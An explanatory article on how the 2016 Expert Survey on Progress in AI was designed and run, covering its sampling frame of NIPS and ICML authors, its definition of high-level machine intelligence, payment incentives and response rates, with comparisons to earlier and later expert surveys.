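# How the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was designed and carried out

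## What was the 2016 survey and why was it run?

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was an online survey of machine learning researchers about the future of their field. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a small research organization in Berkeley, California, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans and collected answers from 3 May to 28 June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Many of the questions asked for dates or probabilities. They covered when machines would be able to fold laundry or write a bestselling novel, when they would outperform people at everything, and how good or bad the long-run result was likely to be.

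Two forecasts drew most of the attention. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) averaged the respondents' probability curves. The average gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the paper called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The same method gave 122 years for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, although the two questions look similar.

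### The people, the money and the paper

Grace, Dafoe and Evans had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University, and Dafoe and Zhang worked in the political science department at Yale. Grace said in a podcast interview, *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that AI Impacts amounted to about two full-time people. It aimed to work out when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow, mostly by breaking those questions into smaller ones that people could answer. Its approaches included asking experts and studying trends in computing hardware and software.

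The survey could also show how widely researchers held a view, whether or not their forecasts were right. By 2017 people had begun to describe worry about AI risk as mainstream among researchers. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) pointed out that public statements alone cannot settle whether such a view is widespread or held by a loud minority. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that researchers' direct guesses about when high-level AI will arrive are only a small amount of evidence about the date.

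In their acknowledgments, the five authors thank the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies) and the Open Philanthropy Project (a grantmaker), but they don't say who paid for what. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, lists a recommended grant of $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for Grace's work on AI Impacts, under a program financed by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also recommended $32,000 for AI Impacts' general costs. *AI Impacts — General Support*, a record of that grant from its partner foundation Good Ventures, dates the award to December 2016, more than five months after the last answers came in, so the money may have helped with the analysis but is unlikely to have paid for the fieldwork.

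All three funders took the risks of advanced AI seriously, so a reader might wonder whether the survey was biased toward their views. Grace addressed this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing mainly about the 2023 repeat of the survey (it was also repeated in 2022 and 2024). Grace argued that money for such work had been easy to find, which left little reason to go out of one's way to please a funder, and that much of the money was spent on reducing bias by paying respondents. Since this is an interested party's argument about motives, it probably matters more that the team published all the questions, so anyone can check them for slanted wording.

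The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2017, almost a year after the survey closed, on arXiv, a public repository that does not require peer review. Grace apologized for the wait, explaining that the team had worried that releasing results early would spoil their news value for academic publishers. The preprint still spread quickly. Altmetric, a company that measures online attention to research, ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017.

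The peer-reviewed version, *When will AI exceed human performance?*, was published on 31 July 2018 in volume 62 of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), with "Viewpoint" in front of its title. In the call for papers for its special track on AI and society, JAIR described a viewpoint as a short article of up to 2,000 words that may rest more on opinion than a regular article. A viewpoint doesn't have to contain primary data, though it may present "sociological" data, and it still goes through peer review. The label is a slightly odd fit for a paper devoted to new survey data.

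AI Impacts' web page *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the answers more fully than the paper and includes questions that the paper leaves out. Grace compiled the page and warns there that the other authors have not vetted much of the specific analysis, so it is a little less authoritative than the paper where the two overlap.

### Some survey terms, with an example

Suppose a seed merchant wants to know what share of a county's farmers plan to sow clover next spring. Nobody has a complete list of farmers, so the merchant uses the farmers' union membership roll, which has 1,000 names. The roll is the *sampling frame*, the list from which survey organizers choose whom to invite. Farmers who never joined the union will not get a letter, and the merchant cannot tell from the replies whether they differ from union members.

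The merchant writes to all 1,000 members and 200 answer, which is a *response rate* of 20%. Say that 300 of the 1,000 really do plan to sow clover. Clover growers like talking about clover, so 120 of them answer, against 80 of the other 700. The merchant now sees 60% in favor of clover when the true figure is 30%. This error is *non-response bias*, and its size follows from a simple identity:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

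Here the bias is 0.8 × (60% − 22.5%), or 30 percentage points. If 60 clover growers and 140 others had answered, the response rate would still have been 20%, but the bias would have been zero. A low response rate therefore makes a large error possible but doesn't show that there is one. The American Association for Public Opinion Research notes in *Response Rates* (2022) that pollsters long took a higher rate to mean a more accurate survey, but that the relationship has since become much less clear.

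Suppose a merchant prints two versions of a letter to farmers. One reads "Do you plan to sow clover?" and the other reads "Do you plan to sow clover, given the price of seed?" He tosses a coin to decide which version each farmer gets. This is *random assignment*. It makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. Survey researchers call this a *question wording effect*. Pew Research Center ran an experiment of this kind in January 2019, asking half of its respondents about the availability of jobs in their area and the other half about "good" jobs, and found a gap between the two groups' answers.

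The two groups can still differ by chance. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a political scientists' guide, describes the difference between groups as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise. With 100 farmers on each version, a gap of five or even ten points could easily be luck. The coin toss also doesn't correct for non-response. If too many clover growers reply, both halves will contain too many of them and both percentages will be too high, though the comparison between the two wordings will still be fair for the farmers who answered.

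### The poll of 2012–13

The main model for the 2016 survey was a poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace and colleagues adapted its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and thanked Bostrom for inspiring their work. Earlier polls had mostly been small and held at single conferences, with 21 respondents at one in 2009 and 35 at another in 2011. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) instead sent a short online questionnaire to four groups, with up to two reminders. They asked when HLMI would arrive and how likely it was that "superintelligence", meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, would follow within 30 years.

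| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
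| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All four together | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

The four groups had little in common beyond an interest in AI. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophy conference's participants as theory-minded and often critical of large claims about progress, and the AGI participants as committed to the view that the field should return to building general intelligence. Members of the Greek association and the most cited authors mostly did technical work. The first two groups also knew Müller and Bostrom from conferences the two men had organized or hosted, while most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of either man. Müller and Bostrom saw this difference reflected in the response rates.

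The trouble comes in the bottom row. AGI participants made up 20% of those invited but 42% of the answers, while the Greek association made up 46% of those invited and only 15% of the answers. The pooled figures therefore depend heavily on which group was keenest to reply. On superintelligence within 30 years the pooled median of 75% matches no group at all: it falls between the AGI participants' 90% and the 50% to 60% of everyone else. The pooled year for HLMI, 2040, is the AGI group's own, and the other three medians are eight to ten years later. (Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answer once for each, so even the 170 is not quite a count of individuals.)

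Reweighting the groups would not fix the total, because nobody knows the right weights. Although the proportion of the world's AI experts who are Greek is a factual matter, the proportion who are "AGI people" depends on whom one counts as an expert, and the four lists together do not represent any population. Müller and Bostrom also published the results for each group, so readers lose little by ignoring the total. The 2016 team avoided the problem by using one kind of list, made up of people who published at two conferences in a single year.

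Non-response was a problem within each group too. The invitation to the most cited authors named the subject and Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so recipients' views on the topic could have affected whether they replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, declined, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. Their forecasts gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers were too few to settle much.

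### A more demanding definition

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human." They coined a new term because phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular camps, and "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance. But "most" and "typical" are vague. One expert replied that he or she could not tell what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

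Grace's team worried that respondents to earlier polls had pictured a fairly modest kind of AI. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that some people took "human-level" AI to mean AI that couldn't do AI research, because the ordinary human can't do it either. The term also left out cost, and a machine that does a person's work for a billion dollars an hour is very different from one that does it for a human wage. The team spent about half a day on the wording and settled on the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."

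Each change makes the standard harder to meet. "Most professions" became "every task", and machines now had to beat people rather than match them, and do so more cheaply. However, the plural "machines" does seem to allow a different system for each task. Two instructions on the questionnaire also make the standard somewhat easier to meet. Respondents were to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine nobody chose to use would still count. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that the team meant the best human performer at each task, but the printed definition has only "human workers", so a respondent in a hurry could have pictured an average one.

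Grace and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, a less demanding definition should produce earlier dates. The earlier polls used less demanding definitions, and their median dates for a 50% chance of something like HLMI were indeed earlier, ranging from 2035 to 2050, compared with 2057 for the 2016 question closest to them in form. Grace found the later date surprising because machine learning had moved so fast in the meantime, but the stricter definition made it less surprising. It is hard to say how much of the gap the definition explains, because the 2016 survey also went to different people, several years later.

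## Who was invited, and whom do they represent?

Researchers were eligible for the survey if they had published a paper in 2015 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then called NIPS, now NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, and these two are among the most selective in machine learning. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 of the eligible researchers.

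The survey team tried to reach every author rather than a sample, so the results don't depend on which authors were randomly selected. The answers could still misrepresent the authors' views if some never received an invitation or ignored the one they got. Ignored invitations are a much larger gap, since only 21% replied, but missing invitations are harder to measure.

### How complete was the list?

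Grace and colleagues don't report how many distinct authors the two conferences had or where the email addresses came from, so the share of those authors who received an invitation is unknown. A reader could count the authors in the published proceedings, but the count wouldn't show which of them the team failed to reach.

Later surveys in the series give a rough idea of how many researchers' addresses can be found. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team took addresses from conference papers, other public data and the records of two earlier surveys. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report collecting about 21,800 names and finding addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. Messages to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, leaving working addresses for about 85% of the names. If the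 2016 team did about as well, it drew its 1,634 invitations from a list of perhaps 1,800 to 1,900 people.

That is a guess, but it suggests a modest gap. The gap would matter mainly if the missing authors were unusual in some way. A likely example is people who had just left a university for a company, because the email address on their paper may have stopped working.

### What a list of authors gains and loses

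The main advantage is that nobody got onto the list by being interested in advanced AI, as many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. A person could qualify by publishing at ICML on faster sampling algorithms, without having an opinion about HLMI. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so surveying those who work on it tends to produce early forecasts. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, recommends surveying a wider group of researchers for this reason in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

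Outsiders can also check the list by looking up who published at these conferences in 2015. They can argue about whether these were the right conferences, and apply the same rule to a later year. Because the team had the names of the people it invited, it could look up public information about those who did not reply.

The omissions are large, though. Much of robotics, planning, automated reasoning, computer vision and language research appears at other conferences. A leading machine learning researcher with no paper at either conference in 2015 was off the list too, as were company engineers who build AI systems but do not publish. Among respondents, Grace and colleagues found that 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry. (The figures add up to 103%, so a few people presumably had a foot in both.)

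In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found little difference between industry and academic respondents on the long-run effects of HLMI. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups, and that of an extremely good one was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia. This is mildly reassuring about the shortage of industry people on the 2016 list, but the industry respondents in 2023 were all published authors, and engineers who never publish might think differently. The 2016 respondents may also have leaned further toward academia than the list did. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, and those who replied were more likely to work in academia than those who didn't.

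The list also included some people who might not call themselves AI researchers. Most of the highly cited respondents in 2016 worked in machine learning, but some worked in statistics, theoretical computer science or neuroscience.

Each author counted once, so a doctoral student who ran the experiments had the same weight as the head of the laboratory, and a paper with six authors could add six people to the list, compared with one for a solo paper. The median career among respondents was six years, so about half had started in 2010 or later and had worked only in a period of fast progress. They might have been more optimistic than colleagues who remembered the "AI winters", when funding fell sharply after inflated expectations.

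Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the HLMI forecasts and found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted the date a person gave. So counting professors more heavily than students would probably have changed the result very little.

Forecasts differed greatly by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years to an even chance of HLMI, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. About 31% of respondents took their first degree in Asia, 27% in Europe and 25% in North America. Surveying two conferences with a different regional mix could have produced quite a different overall forecast, even if their authors were just as accomplished.

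Other organizers surveyed only eminent researchers. In March 2016, two months before the 2016 survey opened, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to ask when "superintelligence" would arrive, offering four possible answers. Eighty replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that two thirds of them chose "more than 25 years", a quarter chose "never", and none expected it within ten years. These options are too coarse to show whether eminent researchers expected slower progress than the average author, because the 2016 survey's median date for HLMI was also more than 25 years away. HLMI is also a different standard from superintelligence.

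### Experts on what?

The 2016 team used "AI experts" in their paper's subtitle and "machine learning researchers" in its abstract. The second phrase is more accurate, and the difference matters because the questions went well beyond machine learning.

Respondents were clearly experts on some of the survey's questions. One set covered progress in the research area a respondent had worked in longest, over the time they had worked in it, and few people could answer those questions better. Milestones such as learning to recognize an object from a single picture, or outperforming professional testers at Atari games, were also close to many respondents' work. But the team asked about folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and running a five-kilometer race on two legs too, and most people who build robots were not invited. Other questions covered surgery, retail sales, bestselling novels and the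 long-run effect of HLMI on humanity, for which a doctorate in machine learning is limited preparation. The team assigned milestones at random, not by specialty, so a theorist could easily be asked to predict when a machine would be able to fold laundry.

Respondents reported how much they had already thought about when HLMI or something like it would arrive:

| Amount of thought | Share of respondents |
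|---|---|
| Very little | 6% |
| A little | 27% |
| A moderate amount | 28% |
| A lot | 31% |
| A great deal | 8% |

A third said they had given the matter little or very little thought, so the survey may have been the first time they tried to put numbers on it. Another 39% chose one of the top two answers. People rated themselves, so "a lot" might mean years of reading to one person and a few conversations to another.

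In 2023 the share of respondents who had thought extensively about timing was again about 8%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, argues that this low share counts against the idea that many respondents saw AI's future as an ideological cause. That seems right, but the low share also means that few respondents had studied the question nearly as carefully as they studied their own research topics.

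It is less clear whether thinking more about the issue changes people's answers. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot or a great deal about it gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. The preprint on that survey also reports a larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with another table in the same appendix, which gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, because the median must be above 10% if 71% of a group answer above 10%. The gap between 9% and 5% is safer to use, but it could arise because thinking about AI risk makes people worry or because worry makes them think about it.

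The 2016 team acknowledged that AI experts might not be good at forecasting, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They replied that progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been fairly regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that the average of many forecasts tends to be more accurate than the forecast of a randomly chosen person. In the journal article on the later surveys, Grace and colleagues were blunter, describing their respondents as experts in AI research but not in AI forecasting.

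The choice of experts can change the answer a great deal. The same article describes a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38%. Nobody yet knows which group is closer to the truth. The 2016 survey collected the opinions of one kind of expert, and those opinions deserve most weight on technical questions near the respondents' own work.

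### Do the answers hold outside machine learning?

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, surveyed some of the people whom the 2016 team had left out. Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, he collected answers from 200 AI conference authors and 101 roboticists. The AI authors came from two general conferences, AAAI's 2015 meeting and the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The roboticists were either authors at a leading robotics conference in 2016 or Fellows of the field's main professional society. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists.

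In the final version of their paper, Grace and colleagues compare these dates with their median of 2057, which comes only from respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording, the closest match to Walsh's question. A gap of four to eight years is small for a forecast four decades ahead, so the comparison seems to show that researchers across AI have similar expectations.

However, Walsh kept Müller and Bostrom's easier definition of HLMI. The 2016 respondents had a stricter definition, so they should have given a later date if the two groups had the same expectations, but they gave an earlier one. Taken at face value, this suggests that machine learning researchers expected faster progress than their colleagues elsewhere in AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the similar dates seem to show.

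Other differences make even that conclusion uncertain. Before answering the HLMI question, Walsh's respondents went through 70 occupations, from a list by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, and marked which were at risk of automation within two decades. AI Impacts reports that in the 2016 survey, people who considered a few specific occupations and then estimated when all occupations would be automated gave far later dates than people asked directly about HLMI. The comparison is inexact because the final question also differed. Still, considering occupations first could have led Walsh's respondents to give later dates, hiding the effect of the easier definition.

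According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, respondents chose from eight options: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, and never. Walsh calculated the medians of 2061 and 2065 by interpolating between the two nearest dates, so they show only that the middle respondent in each group fell somewhere between 2050 and 2075. That range is wide enough to include 2057 and many other forecasts. The dates for a 90% chance of HLMI, 2109 and 2118, depend even more on the method because they lie beyond the last dated option.

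The samples also have problems. AAAI and IJCAI accept papers on machine learning as well as planning and reasoning, so some of Walsh's 200 AI experts may well have been on the 2016 team's list. Half of the list Walsh drew those experts from was more than five years old. Walsh doesn't report how many people received the questionnaire, so nobody can calculate a response rate. In the robotics group, Walsh kept sending it out until at least 100 people had replied.

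The most useful comparisons in Walsh's survey are between its own groups, since they all answered the same questions. The medians for AI experts and roboticists were only four years apart. That suggests the absence of roboticists did little to distort the 2016 forecast for HLMI, though it doesn't show how they would have answered about laundry or LEGO. The choice of whom to survey can still matter a lot. Walsh also put the questions to 548 readers of an article on the news site The Conversation, and their median was 2039, more than twenty years earlier than the experts'. Müller and Bostrom got almost the same date, 2040, using the same definition with a pool full of AGI enthusiasts.

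In the first version of their paper, posted in May 2017, Grace and colleagues called their sample larger and "more representative" than any before it. Walsh's paper appeared the following month, and Grace and colleagues left the comparison out of their final version. That was sensible, because there is no agreement about who the AI experts are, and without it no one can say that one sample represents *AI experts* better than another. Grace and colleagues did have a good case that their respondents represented machine learning authors better than Müller and Bostrom's represented any single population.

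### How later surveys drew up their lists

The 2019 survey again invited everyone from the two conferences. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings, but they changed the definition of HLMI to machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and kept the old definition for them. This helped because a survey's results can change when people change their minds or when different people are surveyed, and only asking the same people again can separate the two. Only 84 replied, and the team could match the forecasts of just 49.

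For 2022, AI Impacts returned to the original definition and randomly split the 2021 authors with another survey team. A random half represents the whole list, apart from chance differences, so the split reduced precision somewhat but introduced no new bias. In 2023 the team expanded to six venues by adding AAAI, IJCAI, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

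| Survey | Whose names were on the list | People contacted | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 |
| Walsh, AI group, 2017 | AAAI authors, 2015, and IJCAI authors, 2011 | not reported | 200 |
| Walsh, robotics group, 2017 | Robotics conference authors, 2016, and society Fellows | not reported | 101 |
| 2019, new respondents | ICML and NeurIPS authors, 2018 | 2,652 | 524 |
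| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues, 2022 | 20,066 | 2,778 |

Half of the 2022 list was more than two and a half times as long as the full 2016 list. The rule for inclusion was the same, but many more people were publishing at NeurIPS or ICML by then. Comparing 2016 with later years therefore means comparing different populations as well as different dates.

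The 2023 expansion offers another test of whether the two original conferences were too narrow. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of respondents, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. On its own this is a weak check, because a group will always resemble a whole of which it is more than half. If *a* is the average answer in the NeurIPS and ICML group and *b* is the average among everyone else, then:

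full sample = 0.58*a* + 0.42*b*

*a* − full sample = 0.42 × (*a* − *b*)

So a ten-point disagreement between the two groups would show up as a gap of only about four points. The article also includes a more useful direct comparison, in which respondents from the four new venues and the two original ones had similar opinions.

This result partly supports the 2016 choice of conferences. ICLR and JMLR are machine learning venues, so only AAAI and IJCAI broadened the sample much beyond machine learning, and none of the six venues specializes in robotics, vision or language. The result also describes researchers in 2023, when machine learning had already spread through most of AI. Machine learning researchers may have differed more from other AI researchers in 2016.

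Some recent surveys use a different kind of list. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth round of a monthly survey called LEAP, carried out in April and May 2026. Its panel includes leading AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. These groups fill several gaps in the 2016 frame, and economists and forecasters seem better suited than machine learning students to questions about jobs or distant dates. But such a panel depends on the organizers' judgment about who counts as a leading expert, and outsiders can't rebuild it from a conference program. A plain list of authors is still better for finding out how common a view is among working researchers, which was one of the things the 2016 survey could show.

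## How were researchers persuaded to answer?

Grace and colleagues invited the 1,634 authors by email. They worried that researchers with strong views would be keener than others to fill in a survey about the future of AI, so they left its content and goals out of the invitation. They also made the survey short and confidential and offered to pay researchers for completing it.

A short survey takes less time, so even someone with little interest in the subject might answer it. Confidentiality reassures people whose opinions could embarrass them in front of colleagues or an employer. Money gives everyone a reason to answer that has nothing to do with AI. But these measures only affect who takes part if people know about them when deciding whether to answer.

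### The email

AI Impacts published the questionnaire, but no available source reproduces the 2016 invitation email, so its subject line, sender and signature are unknown. It is also unknown whether the email mentioned the 12 minutes or the money.

The 2023 invitation is only a loose guide to what the 2016 emails may have said. In it, Grace and colleagues described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", gave some of their names and affiliations, and linked to earlier surveys in the series. The 2016 team had no earlier surveys to link to, and Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the wording of the emails varied from survey to survey.

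In 2022 Grace tested whether the names on the email affected the response rate. The invitations carried different combinations of affiliations and logos from Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI), or none at all. AI Impacts reports that every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates did vary with the affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford together with its own Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace warns that this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the email were changing at the same time and some versions went to very few people.

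It is still modest evidence that the sender's identity had little effect on how many people answered. It is weaker evidence about who answered, because a MIRI logo could attract some researchers and put off just as many others.

Müller and Bostrom took nearly the opposite approach in their earlier poll. They named the subject and Bostrom's book, and asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided." This gives skeptics a reason to take part, but it also tells them exactly what they would be contributing to, which could put them off. A vague email avoids that problem but may lose people who would gladly have answered if they had known the subject. The 2016 team doesn't report testing a vague email against an open one, so we don't know how many people didn't answer because the email was vague.

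Contacting researchers repeatedly probably matters more than how the messages are worded. In the 2022 survey, the response rate roughly doubled after several reminders, from 8% or 9% to about 17%. In 2023 the team sent an announcement before the invitation and at least four reminders after it. Grace and colleagues don't mention reminders in their paper on the 2016 survey, although it ran for eight weeks, which was long enough to send several.

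### From the consent page to the last page

Researchers who clicked on the link first saw a consent page. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire exported from the survey software, reproduces the page ("ESPAI" is short for Expert Survey on Progress in AI). The consent page described a study of progress in artificial intelligence and gave an estimated median time of 12 minutes. It included a promise to keep responses confidential and a request for people's "current best guesses", since many of the questions were uncertain. It also stated that participants could stop at any time and gave contact details for Yale University's Human Subjects Committee, which oversees research on people.

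Researchers who clicked through from the vague email soon learned what the survey covered. The consent page still did not mention danger or machines outperforming people, but the first of the survey's seven numbered steps asked about HLMI or the automation of jobs, and the third gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who disliked the direction of the questions could close the page.

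Figures from 2023 suggest that few people did this. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of those who looked at the questions that year left without answering any. Since 2,778 people did answer, roughly 3,270 must have looked:

2,778 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 3,270 people who saw a question

3,270 − 2,778 ≈ 490 people who saw a question and left

Of the 18,459 people for whom the team had working email addresses, about 15,200 never reached a question, and they make up about 97% of those who didn't respond. Some may have opened the consent page, but most people who didn't respond must have decided before seeing what the survey asked. If 2016 was similar, the invitation email, which nobody has published, affected who took part far more than the questionnaire did.

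The 2016 team could probably have checked this, because the software recorded clicks and time spent on the consent page and on each group of questions, which should show where people gave up. The published results don't include those records.

Two promises on the consent page were a little weaker than they may sound. The estimated time of 12 minutes was a median, so about half of respondents could expect to take longer. The team also promised confidentiality, not anonymity. They knew who had answered, so a researcher with unpopular opinions had to trust them to keep those opinions private. They needed the names to pay people, look up respondents' careers and write to them again in 2019.

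On the last page, the survey team thanked respondents and promised to send them results. The page named four investigators: Grace and Salvatier of MIRI, Dafoe of Yale and Zhang of MIT. Evans, the paper's fifth author, was not listed. The affiliations also differ from those in the paper, which doesn't place anyone at MIRI or MIT. The team then asked respondents whether they wanted public recognition as expert participants, and whether they wanted an invitation to a survey on automation and jobs that an Oxford group was planning.

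All of this came too late to affect that person's decision to take part. Assuming the email didn't mention MIRI, a researcher who distrusted or admired the institute learned of the connection only after answering. The page might have influenced other people, because the survey stayed open for eight weeks and a respondent could describe the page to colleagues who hadn't yet replied.

It could also have affected later surveys. When Zhang and colleagues wrote to the 352 respondents again in 2019, 24% answered, compared with 20% of the researchers they contacted for the first time. Such a small difference is slightly surprising, because people who have already answered one survey should be more willing than average to answer another. Three years had passed, though, and some of the addresses had probably stopped working.

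### A one-in-ten chance of $250

Grace and colleagues don't give the amount of the reward in their paper. The last page of the questionnaire does, telling respondents that the team was sending "every 10th person" $250. Before knowing the outcome, each respondent could value this at:

0.1 × $250 = $25

The expected total for 352 respondents is 352 × $25 = $8,800. If the team paid exactly every tenth respondent, it made 35 payments of $250 and spent $8,750. For a 12-minute survey, $25 is equivalent to $125 an hour, which is generous for a doctoral student and perhaps unremarkable for a senior researcher at a technology company.

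No available source shows whether the invitation stated the same terms. According to the paper, the team invited participants by email and offered them a reward for completing the survey. This suggests that people knew about the money beforehand, most likely from the email, because the consent page doesn't mention payment. The email could have promised a one-in-ten chance of $250 or just "a reward", and these would probably have had different effects. If it promised nothing, the money could have persuaded hardly anyone to take part.

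Early respondents may have seen different terms from those on the surviving printout of the last page, though nothing suggests that the payment changed. The printout's heading includes what looks like a date, 17 May 2016, two weeks after the first answers came in. AI Impacts also mentions an initial round in which a few people may have received a slightly different version of one question.

Paying every respondent $25 would have cost the same as giving each a one-in-ten chance of $250. Anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the certain $25, and an email from a stranger about a chance to win money can look like a scam. On the other hand, $250 is more eye-catching, and 35 payments are much easier to make than 352 when respondents live all over the world. The team that ran the 2023 survey paid everyone, and had to hire a payment company and warn people that in some countries they could only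 direct the money to charity.

Payment should attract people who don't care much about the subject, as the team wanted. It should also appeal most to people with less money, so the 2016 respondents might have included more students and fewer well-paid industry researchers. That would be a new bias, but probably one with little effect on the HLMI forecasts, because seniority didn't predict the date a person gave.

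### The payment trial of 2023

The 2023 team tested the effect of payment on response rates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team put all 20,066 email addresses in random order, then assigned the first 1,003 to a paid group and the next 1,003 to an unpaid group. The payment was $50, or a donation of the same value, for a survey estimated to take a median of 16 minutes. Both groups received invitations on 11 October. By 15 October the paid group had answered at a "substantially" higher rate, and the team decided to offer $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group.

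Grace and colleagues don't give the two rates in their preprint, even in its appendices, so a reader can't tell whether payment raised the response by a quarter or doubled it. The groups were at least large enough to detect a fairly small effect. Suppose that 8% of the unpaid group answered, about the same as in 2022 before reminders. The standard error of the difference between two such groups, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

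√(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,003) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

By the usual rule of two standard errors, a gap of more than about 2.4 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Any gap the team considered "substantial" was presumably larger than that.

The trial ran for only four days and included one reminder. Some of the people who answered quickly for $50 might have answered without payment a week later. The team could no longer test this once it had made the unpaid group the same offer. It had good practical reasons to stop the trial early, since it was about to write to another 18,000 people.

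For the 2016 survey, the trial mainly supports the idea that money persuades AI researchers to answer. It compared a guaranteed $50 with nothing, so it doesn't show the effect of a one-in-ten chance of $250. The published reports also don't compare the opinions of the paid and unpaid groups, which would have tested more directly whether payment reduces bias. At an 8% response rate, the unpaid group would have had only about 80 respondents, too few for a precise comparison. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 in a future survey and estimating the effect.

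If all 2,778 respondents had claimed their $50, the payments would have cost about $139,000, nearly 16 times the likely cost of the rewards in 2016. Grace mentions about $100,000 and some 2,000 payments, so many respondents may not have claimed the money.

### Was 21.5% a good response?

The 2016 response rate was 352 ÷ 1,634, or 21.5%, which the paper rounds to 21%. The later surveys in the series had lower rates:

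| Survey | Calculation | Response rate | Whose answers count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 ÷ 1,634 | 21.5% | not stated | everyone contacted |
| 2019, new respondents | 524 ÷ 2,652 | 19.8% | includes people who gave no forecasts | everyone contacted |
| 2022 | 738 ÷ about 4,271 | 17.3% | includes some partial answers | everyone contacted |
| 2023 | 2,778 ÷ 18,459 | 15.0% | anyone who answered at least one question | working addresses only |

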